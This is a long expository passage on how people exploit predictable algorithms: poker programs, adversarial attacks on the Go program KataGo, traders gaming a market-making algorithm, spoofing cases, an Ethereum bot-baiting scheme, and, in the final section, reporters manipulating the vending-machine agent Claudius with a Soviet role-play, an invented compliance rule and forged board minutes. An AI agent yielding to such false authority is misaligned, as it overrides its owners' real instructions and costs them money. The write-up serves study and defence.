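Lisý and Bowling's opponent could look up how a program would play every hand the program might hold. Programs that were nearly equal against one another lost more to this opponent than they would have lost by folding every hand. Claudico was not tested, but its developers had built it in much the same way. If it was similarly exploitable, four of the world's best players found only a small part of its weaknesses. They had to infer its strategy from the hands they saw.

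### Four professionals against Libratus

Communications of the ACM reported that the Carnegie Mellon group scrapped Claudico after the 2015 defeat and started again. The new program, Libratus, played Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou in January 2017. The four players played 120,000 hands in 20 days and shared a $200,000 prize according to how well each did.

Spice and Allen (2017) report in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* that the professionals worked together, exchanging notes and tips every day. Each night they also reviewed records of the hands from the university. After six days they were within $50,000 of Libratus in play money, and they decided to reraise every hand with a bet size they thought it handled badly. Kim called this a "crazy strategy we would never do online" in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). The strategy failed, and by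 the end of the ninth day Libratus led by $459,154.

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, a margin of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, describe its method in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It had three parts:

- **A blueprint.** Before the match, Libratus played simulated games against itself to find a near-equilibrium strategy for a simplified game. This gave it a detailed plan for the first two betting rounds and a rough one for the last two.
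- **Calculation during the hand.** From the third round on, and earlier if little of the hand remained, it worked out a more precise strategy for the actual cards and bets. It calculated a response to an unfamiliar bet instead of rounding the bet to a familiar size, which removed much of Claudico's problem.
- **A self-improver.** Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the early rounds. Each night, software picked out first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. A supercomputer worked out responses to them, and the ones that were ready by morning became part of the blueprint.

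Tuomas Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that the system patched the three most important holes each night. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that large holes sometimes took longer.

Libratus's self-improver used the professionals' bets to find gaps in the program's own strategy rather than mistakes in theirs, and the repairs would have worked against any opponent. When a group pools its discoveries and uses them heavily, its play therefore also helps such a program find what to fix. Libratus also varied its bet sizes, which made it harder to study. When it began its detailed calculation in a hand, it raised or lowered them all by a random amount of up to 8%, so the professionals kept facing new sizes.

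#### Weaknesses that were never there

Kim told Aupperlee that the professionals were "one step behind Libratus every day". When they thought they had found a weakness, either Libratus had patched it by the next day or they had been wrong.

Luck made the second kind of mistake hard to avoid. Brown and Sandholm's significance figure (p = 0.0002) implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands over the whole match. For a single day of 6,000 hands, the standard error would be about 18, which is larger than Libratus's advantage. Luck alone could easily move the day's total by $100,000 in either direction, so one good day was very weak evidence that a new strategy worked. The professionals also lacked the on-screen statistics they used online. McAulay said they were never sure during play whether Libratus had started folding less.

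It is also unclear how much the nightly repairs contributed, since the professionals never played a version of Libratus without them. The program's play late in the hand was a major strength even apart from the repairs. Sandholm said the professionals began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds. Libratus still rounded bets in those early rounds, but they were also the part of the game that the self-improver repaired.

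### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player who always chooses paper against the program that favours rock would lose £1 a round if the program switched to scissors. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without taking this kind of risk, but they disproved this in 2015, according to Jeary and Turrini.

Their method depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected winnings even against equilibrium play. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. If a player picks each move with probability one third, her opponent breaks even on average with any strategy, even playing rock every time. To profit from an opponent who always plays rock, she would have to leave the equilibrium and risk losing money on average.

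The game now gets a fourth move, "pass", which hands the other player 50p if she has chosen anything else. Nobody should pass. If the opponent passes twice while our player is using her equilibrium strategy, she has received £1 in gifts. She can then risk playing paper for one round, because the worst outcome, losing to scissors, costs her £1 and takes her back to zero, the value of the game. If the opponent plays rock, she wins £1 and has £2 to risk.

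The budget leaves out her luck. If she is choosing at random and happens to play paper against rock, the £1 she wins doesn't count, because she was equally likely to lose it. Poker is harder to score because a strategy also covers hands the opponent did not hold. In the version Jeary and Turrini describe, players see each other's cards at the end of each hand. The method counts what the opponent did with those cards and assumes the opponent would have played every other hand perfectly, so it doesn't overestimate the gifts.

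One version of the method plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget covers the full risk of playing a best response to its model of the opponent. However, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for full no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini instead measure safety against the worst result that the player's ordinary strategy already risked. The player can then start from an approximate equilibrium, but with the weaker guarantee that she will do no worse on average than that worst case.

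Libratus used a related idea when calculating its strategy late in a hand. In Sandholm's example, if an opponent made a mistake worth $372, Libratus could choose from strategies that gave back up to $372 and still be ahead. It used this freedom to find better strategies in general, and Brown and Sandholm say it mostly did not try to exploit its opponents.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) continues the work on safe exploitation. It describes agents that calculate a response to a model of the opponent, then check how much that response could lose to the best possible opponent in the full game. The risk an agent may take depends on how confident it is in its model.

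### How an attacker beat a superhuman Go program

Someone with a private copy of a program can search without this caution, because losing to the copy has no consequences. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this advantage against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players in Go take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

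KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used the output to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it had a chance of winning, and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

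The first adversary exploited the scoring rules to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if that territory were already secure. Under the computer rules it was using, though, territory containing those stones didn't count. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

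The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary found a more serious flaw. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

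Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo was already much stronger than any human when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million took more than an hour per move, even on expensive home computers.

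The adversary could beat KataGo, which could beat any amateur, but it was a terrible Go player in general and lost to amateurs itself. Training it took substantial computing power, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. But once the pattern was known, people could use it without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

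The ring pattern also worked against other Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it had learned to predict KataGo's moves, not theirs. People adapted better and used the pattern to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. A player can therefore learn a weakness from an open-source program and use it against a private one.

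Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, some of them professionally, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these flaws before. A strong player has little reason to try a plan that loses to amateurs. The adversary had no habit of avoiding such plans, and it could play far more practice games than any person.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks. It won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring but building it slightly differently.

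Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence by training new adversaries against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then included more positions and more training. The second was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo trained against each new adversary before the researchers trained the next one. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its judgement of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

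| Defence | Attack | Positions searched by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from chosen positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
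| Same network and adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" trick, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won most of its games against the nine-round network when the network searched 512 positions, but almost none when it searched 4,096. Any particular attack was also easy to defend against. The defended networks generally beat the adversaries they had already met, but failed against newly trained ones. To a human player, the various rings looked much alike and were about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had evidently not learned the general idea behind them. Tseng and colleagues tested no network later than May 2024, and a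 few more years of training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

Players can search for weaknesses without a research laboratory if enough of them can play the program. OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. A few days later, OpenAI opened it to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. OpenAI Five did not learn from these games, so a team that found a winning plan could repeat it, though the totals don't show how many of the defeats came from a repeatable plan. Players did less of this kind of searching against DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar in its online matches that year, because they did not know when they were playing it.

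### Which weaknesses greater strength removes

Anti-computer chess largely ended because programs became stronger. Slow plans had worked because programs could not look far enough ahead, and faster computers and better programs directly reduced that problem. Better methods also directly reduced the trouble that the poker program Claudico had with unfamiliar bets. In simplified poker games small enough for exact measurement, Brown and Sandholm found that programs were less than a tenth as exploitable when they calculated a response to the actual bet as when they rounded it to a familiar size.

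More search reduced the adversary's win rate against KataGo, but KataGo still lost most of the games despite being far beyond human strength. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and suspect training by self-play. A program that practises only against an equally strong copy of itself improves in the positions that strong play produces. It rarely meets an opponent who spends a hundred moves building up a hopeless-looking position, so it may never learn that the position is dangerous. If they are right, getting better at ordinary Go would not necessarily fix the weakness.

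Developers sometimes have to choose between beating ordinary opponents and resisting ones who study the program. Removing a poker program's rarest moves tends to improve its results against programs that don't adapt, but makes it more predictable. Brown and Sandholm removed these moves from the last two betting rounds when they tested Libratus's blueprint against an earlier program, but kept them in the version that played the professionals.

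Poker programs of this type may be less prone to KataGo's kind of blind spot, because their training considers what would happen after moves that neither side would normally choose. But Libratus's victory is weak evidence that it had no large weaknesses. Only four people searched for them, over 20 days, while luck obscured every result and the program changed overnight. In its match, Libratus also did not face the kinds of opponent that exposed weaknesses in other programs. KataGo had survived years of public use before an adversary with a frozen copy found its blind spot, and Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent won far more from leading poker programs than professionals had won from Claudico.

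## How traders exploit a known trading algorithm

Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, cite an estimate that algorithms take part in up to 70% of trading on the major American and European exchanges. But unlike the opponents of KataGo and Libratus, who knew which program they were playing, traders on an exchange usually don't know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Someone who wants to exploit a trading algorithm therefore has to recognise it by how it reacts.

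### The robot that counted trades instead of shares

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately noticed that the prices of a few rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange moved in an oddly regular way. Their case reached Norway's Supreme Court, whose judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how they traded.

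Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading, was on the other side of nearly all these trades. Its program acted as a market maker, meaning it offered both to buy and to sell a share throughout the day. It set its selling price slightly above its buying price and aimed to earn the difference, known as the spread.

After each trade, the program raised both of its prices if someone had bought from it and lowered them if someone had sold to it. This is sensible in principle, because a purchase may mean that the buyer knows something good about the company. But the program ignored the size of the trade, so a purchase of a few shares moved its prices just as a purchase of thousands did.

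Larsen and Veiby guessed from this regularity that they were dealing with a computer. They then learned from the trade confirmations that the other party was Timber Hill. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that anyone who traded with the program a few times could work out how it behaved.

The traders first bought a fairly large number of shares at the program's normal selling price. Then they made a series of much smaller purchases, each of which pushed the program's prices up. Once the program was offering to buy at well above what they had paid, they sold all their shares back to it.

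In a hypothetical example, a trading program offers to buy a share at 19.90 kroner and sell at 20.00, and it raises both prices by 0.05 after every purchase, regardless of the purchase's size.

| Trade | Shares | Price paid or received | Program's buying price afterwards | Program's selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchase | 5,000 | 20.00 | 19.95 | 20.05 |
| First small purchase | 10 | 20.05 | 20.00 | 20.10 |
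| Second small purchase | 10 | 20.10 | 20.05 | 20.15 |
| (seven more small purchases) | 70 | 20.15 to 20.45 | 20.40 | 20.50 |
| Tenth small purchase | 10 | 20.50 | 20.45 | 20.55 |
| Sale of everything | 5,100 | 20.45 | 20.40 | 20.50 |

The trader pays 100,000 kroner for the first 5,000 shares and 2,027.50 for the other 100. She sells them all for 104,295, for a profit of 2,267.50 before fees. Nearly all the profit comes from the first 5,000 shares. The first two purchases only make up for the spread. Each later purchase raises the value of those 5,000 shares by 0.05 kroner per share, or 250 kroner in total, and requires about 200 kroner, which she gets back when she sells.

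She also earns more by selling all her shares in one trade, because the program lowers its prices after each sale. If it bought only 1,700 shares at a time, she would have to sell at 20.45, 20.40 and 20.35, and her profit would fall to about 2,010 kroner. The real traders sometimes had to split their sales this way.

This trick would not have worked on a program that moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded. If 5,000 shares moved the price by 0.05, ten shares would move it by 0.0001, and the trader would sell for less than she had paid. The small purchases resemble strategic teaching because they are poor trades in themselves but change what the program does next. However, Timber Hill's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn.

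The scheme also needed a quiet market. An exchange matches a buyer with the cheapest offer, so if anyone else had offered shares below the program's raised price, the next small purchase would have gone to that seller and would not have moved the program's prices. Another shareholder could also have sold to the program at the raised price before Larsen and Veiby did. They chose shares that few people traded and usually finished within minutes. They also ran the scheme in reverse by selling many shares, pushing the price down with small sales, and then buying the shares back.

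Finding such a weakness can be very cheap. At the invented prices, a trader who buys ten shares at 20.00 and sells them back at 19.95 loses half a krone plus fees, and sees how far the program moves its prices after a tiny trade. In a busy market she couldn't be sure that her own order had caused the change, but in a quiet one she could find out by repeating the trade a few times. The poker professionals who played Libratus had a much harder task, because luck could hide the effect of a strategy for days.

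Knowing that the other side was a program probably also gave the traders some confidence that the rule would still be there tomorrow.

### What the courts made of it

The stock exchange's surveillance system automatically flagged the trades, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much. Prosecutors later charged Veiby with 42 instances of market manipulation and Larsen with 30. Veiby's gross gain was 243,000 kroner and Larsen's was 156,442, an average of 5,000 to 6,000 kroner each time, though they didn't always make a profit.

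In October 2010, Oslo's district court convicted both men. It gave Veiby a suspended prison sentence of 120 days and ordered him to hand over 165,000 kroner. Larsen got a suspended sentence of 90 days and had to hand over 105,000 kroner. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

Although the result favored the traders, all five judges agreed that the wording of Norwegian law covered what Larsen and Veiby had done. The law, which followed a European directive, banned trades that gave misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that held a price at an artificial level. Justice Webster, who wrote for the majority, distinguished the two men from ordinary speculators, who try to profit from price swings but don't create them. The ban applied even though the trades were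 real and the men could lose money on them. It also didn't matter that the artificial prices lasted only a short time, since the European Court of Justice had ruled in another case that even one second could be enough.

The judges disagreed about whether the law should punish everything its wording covered. An investor who splits a big order into small ones to hide how much he wants to buy also gives a misleading signal about demand, and nobody thinks he should go to prison. The majority held that the law must allow exceptions, and found "with doubt" that this case was one.

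Webster gave several reasons. The traders had acted openly and told no lies. Expert witnesses and others in the industry regarded such trading as generally accepted. Their trading had led Timber Hill to stop changing its prices so irrationally, which made the market more efficient. The traders were also too small to do much harm to the market as a whole.

Webster's last reason concerns trading programs in general. A firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept that some people will make money from its predictable behavior, because a better program might cost more than the losses. (Similarly, in the market game by Dürsch and colleagues, the program that earned the most was one that people could exploit.) Webster was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a pattern that a firm had programmed in advance.

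Justice Tønder, writing for the minority, thought the machine made the case worse. A human trader who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop. The program couldn't correct itself, so the two men could continue for months, creating false prices each time, until the exchange caught them. He argued that if they had wanted to improve the market, they could have told the regulator about the flaw. He also doubted that Timber Hill was the only party affected. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the price of the bank's products.

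The majority's point about openness is perhaps its weakest. The trades were visible on the exchange, but other investors could see only that they came through the same broker, not that one person was behind them all. Webster herself wrote that it took a trained eye to recognise the pattern, and that the activity might have led others to think there was real interest in the shares. She later accepted the experts' view that others had not been misled, because a genuine buyer would have taken all the shares on offer at the lower price before paying more. Both statements may be true of different investors, but they are somewhat hard to reconcile.

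Public opinion was on the traders' side. A Financial Times report, reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, describes them as Robin Hood figures to Norway's trading community. A local reporter who followed the trial attributed this partly to Larsen's charm and partly to dislike of trading algorithms, which some people felt gave big financial houses an unfair advantage. The machine in laboratory studies of guilt usually didn't represent a bank, but here it is hard to tell whether people cared less about the losses because a machine was trading or because the firm was rich.

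### Orders that nobody means to carry out

Larsen and Veiby moved a program's prices by trading with it, whereas a spoofer tries to move them without trading. Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, so that other traders react to supply or demand that isn't there.

Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, works because exchanges publish the orders that are waiting to be filled. If many people seem to want to buy, the price will probably rise, so both people and programs use this information to decide what to do. A program that reacts within milliseconds may act on a large order before the spoofer cancels it.

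In the leading American case, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld a trader's conviction. Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia used two custom programs to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. He had noticed from watching the screen that more trading happened when the orders on one side of the market were much larger than those on the other.

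In one round, he wanted to sell five copper contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price. (Prices are in the exchange's own units and move in steps of at least 5.) His program placed that order and then added large orders to buy at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. Demand seemed to be rising, and someone bought his five contracts at 32,755. The program then did the opposite. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32,750 and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32,770 and 32,765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts back, and the program cancelled the large orders.

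This took about two-thirds of a second and earned him a single price step on five contracts. But his programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders. He made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". One trading firm said Coscia's trading had cost it $480 in 400 milliseconds, another said it had lost $10,000 in an hour, and the founder of a third thought his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

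Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could accept them while they were open, and some people did. He said this put him at risk, at times on orders worth up to $50 million. He also pointed out that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that the law gave no clear way to tell his cancellations from theirs.

The court answered that the difference lies in the trader's intent when placing the order. Many lawful orders end in cancellation. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless someone can fill it completely and at once, but the trader who places it wants it filled. The court found that Coscia never wanted anyone to fill his large orders. His programs canceled them after a fraction of a second, as soon as someone filled part of one, or when the small order had gone through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 36% of his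 small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-speed traders.

A jury had convicted him of spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010, and of commodities fraud, and the trial judge had sentenced him to three years in prison. The decoys were aimed at programs, but this did not affect the outcome.

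The Oslo purchases would not have been spoofing under this definition, since Larsen and Veiby wanted every order to go through. Whether this makes their conduct much better is debatable, because they, like spoofers, placed orders to change a price and not because they wanted what they were ordering. But a trader who has to buy the shares pays for each signal and may be left holding them, while one who cancels in time can send the same signal almost for free. A ban on spoofing therefore removes the cheapest way to mislead an algorithm, but does not itself stop traders from reacting to the algorithm with genuine orders.

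### Bait for trading bots

A more recent case involves programs that were themselves looking for people to exploit. On Ethereum, a public network for trading cryptocurrencies, transactions are visible briefly before they take effect. Some bots watch for large purchases, which tend to push up the price, and buy just before the purchase goes through and sell just after. The victim pays a higher price as a result. Traders call this a sandwich attack because the victim's transaction ends up between two of the bot's.

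Brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno found a way to exploit this habit at the expense of three of the bots' owners. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes the scheme prosecutors alleged. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators, the participants who take turns adding batches of transactions to Ethereum's record. When one of their validators got a turn, they proposed purchases that looked like ideal targets for the bots. The bots responded by buying about $25 million of rarely traded cryptocurrency for immediate resale.

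Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which is meant to stop them from changing a batch once they can see its contents. In an attack that took 12 seconds in April 2023, the brothers used a flaw in MEV-Boost to see the batch early and rearrange it. They turned their own purchases into sales, so they received the bots' money and the bots were left with cryptocurrency that hardly anyone wanted.

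The bots' predictability allowed the brothers to lure them, much as Timber Hill's pricing rule allowed Larsen and Veiby to lead its program, but the brothers also needed the flaw in MEV-Boost to collect the money. The case therefore involved both exploiting an opponent's strategy and breaking the mechanism that everybody was trading through.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. The legal question was whether they had deceived anyone. The prosecution said that the purchases were a trick and that the brothers had posed as an honest validator. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, the defence called this nonsensical, because a validator is just code and can't pose as honest or dishonest. The defence also argued that a proposed transaction contains no promise about its position in the batch.

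The brothers incurred a penalty on Ethereum for one of their steps. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty worked like a rule, and their lawyer called it only a "disincentive". The prosecution pointed to MEV-Boost's written specifications and noted that its makers had fixed the flaw within a day. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow, but Timber Hill would presumably have said the same.

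The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree. On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers, so they will not face a second trial. She found that the prosecution had not shown any material misrepresentation, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She added that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or might have broken some other law.

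Her remark about regulated markets probably explains much of the contrast with Coscia, who also used orders as bait but traded on an exchange where a federal law specifically banned it. The acquittal does not mean that deceiving machines is allowed in general.

### When traders only suspect an algorithm

The people in these cases had worked out roughly what rule a program followed, but most investors know only that algorithms trade in the market. Experiments on whether that vague knowledge changes how people trade have had mixed results.

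Experiments on this question mostly use a market that economists developed in the 1980s to study price bubbles. In Farjam and Kirchkamp's version, six people traded an asset for 15 one-minute rounds. At the end of every round, each unit paid its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 points with equal probability, or 24 on average. A unit was therefore worth 15 × 24 = 360 points at the start, lost 24 points each round, and was worth 144 by the tenth. The participants had a table of these values. Even so, prices in such markets typically climb well above the true value and collapse towards the end.

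The researchers compared two groups of traders, each with 12 markets. All the traders in both groups were human, but only the first group knew this. A third set of markets did include an algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully tell the second group that they might be facing one.

The researchers also gave both groups the same general information about algorithms. They had asked 12 earlier participants how an algorithm would trade and turned the answers into a word cloud. Everyone in the main experiment, including those who knew they were trading only with people, saw the word cloud and was told that the algorithm had been programmed to match it. Participants also knew that the algorithm's earnings would go to a person, so it is unlikely that they traded differently because they cared less about who lost.

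The researchers' statistical model gave odds of 20,000 to 1 that bubbles were smaller in the second group, though the participants were all men, most of them students at one German university. The evidence that prices also moved less from one trade to the next was weaker. The evidence on whether people traded faster or slower was weak, and the working paper contradicts itself on this point. The journal version, *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018), draws the same conclusion about bubbles.

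A likely explanation is that people overpay for an asset when they hope to resell it for even more, and this is a worse bet if some of the other traders may be machines that know what the asset is worth. An experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, which Farjam and Kirchkamp cite, supports this explanation, although it involved no machines. Bubbles shrank when traders were reminded that all the others had also answered questions about how the market worked. But Farjam and Kirchkamp could not rule out that people were less excited when they thought they might be trading with a computer, and other research has linked excitement to larger bubbles.

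The suspicion did not need to be strong. When the researchers asked the second group afterwards whether an algorithm had been active, only 13 of the 72 said yes. Some may have started out more suspicious and changed their minds as they traded.

In two later experiments, by contrast, announcing that robots might be present did not bring prices any closer to the assets' true values. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, studied the possible presence of algorithms that acted as spoofers or market makers. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) studied arbitrage robots, which buy the cheaper of two related assets and sell the more expensive one when their prices are out of line.

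The difference may come from the kind of algorithm people had in mind. Someone who expects a rational trader has reason to doubt that she can sell an overpriced asset later. Someone who expects a spoofer may well conclude that prices will be less reliable, and an arbitrage robot might buy an overpriced asset as long as a related one is even more expensive. The first result may also be partly luck, since it comes from only 24 markets. On this evidence, I would not expect a notice that algorithms are trading to calm a real market, although Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that making traders more aware of algorithms could reduce bubbles.

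Real traders also use algorithms of their own. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let participants choose from a set of robots, start and stop them at will, and continue trading by hand. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets where people could trade only by hand. In the early rounds, trading cost more because the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, and there were sudden crashes and surges that did not occur without robots. Any calming effect of knowing that machines were present was evidently too weak to prevent this.

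None of these experiments tested people against language-model traders. Such a trader might be harder to identify by its reactions than Timber Hill's program was, because it might respond differently to the same order each time. A few ten-share purchases would then reveal much less about what it would do next.

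## How people bargain with and manipulate language-model agents

The Oslo day traders could influence Timber Hill's program only by trading with it. An agent built on a language model also reads what people write to it, so an opponent can argue with it, invent facts or pretend to be its owner. The owner's real instructions also arrive as text, and the agent has to judge from the wording and context whose text to obey, whereas a shop assistant who doubts a message from head office can phone to check.

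An opponent can gain much more by falsely claiming authority than by making a false claim of fact, such as inventing a price from a rival supplier. The false fact usually affects one deal, but an agent that believes the claim of authority may stop bargaining altogether.

### The vending machine in the newsroom

In mid-November 2025, an AI agent named Claudius began running a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, whose Claude model powered the agent, proposed the trial, and the startup Andon Labs set it up. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, described the next three weeks in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

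Anthropic had invited the reporters to stress-test Claudius, so trying to cheat the agent was part of their task. No human shopkeeper was given the same job for comparison. The trial therefore shows what determined people could talk this agent into, but not how much better a human shopkeeper would have done or whether the reporters would have tried as hard to fool a human.

The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen, and it relied on people to pay honestly. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. It looked for products online, set the prices and haggled with staff on Slack, a workplace chat service. In the first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Stern had to approve each purchase. In the second, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without approval.

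At first only a few colleagues were in the chat, and Claudius was strict. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down a request for cigarettes. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours persuading Claudius, in more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free for two hours.

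Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging for goods. He had made the rule up, but Claudius cut every price to zero. Barry's lie seems to have taken much less work than Long's story, though Claudius had already agreed to one giveaway by then.

Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, though the newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because staff returned the PlayStation. Human approval evidently didn't prevent these purchases, but the person approving them was testing the agent and had no business to protect.

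#### The forged board minutes

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version. It ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a supervisor, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again refused price cuts and special requests.

Long came back with forged documents. One presented the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. Another was board minutes saying that the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

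Claudius noticed the trick and told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, in what looked like an attempt to take over Seymour's authority. Seymour replied that Claudius should accept no orders until Long got one of four named people to confirm the meeting. But the two agents kept discussing the matter, and Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

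The agents' suspicion was correct, but it had no lasting effect because nothing outside the conversation held them to it. Even the check Seymour asked for was weak, because one of the four people who could confirm the meeting was "Rob", presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and old conversations filled its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic's customers use. An ordinary version of Claude might therefore have been harder to fool.

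### What helped in Anthropic's own shops

Anthropic had already tried Claudius on its own employees in San Francisco, who talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The company's first report on the trial, *Project Vend*, concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". A second report with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared that December and covers a later phase with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London.

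Weeks when the business lost money became rare in the second phase. Anthropic made many changes, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but it considers set procedures one of the most useful. Claudius had to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. It could also see what it had paid for every item in stock and send customers a payment link before placing an order.

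These controls don't require the agent to recognise a lie. If Claudius can see that a cube cost $50, a customer's story about what cubes are worth matters less. A customer who has to pay first can't cheat the shop by ordering something expensive and then refusing to buy it. The controls offer less protection when someone persuades the agent that its whole purpose has changed, as Long did.

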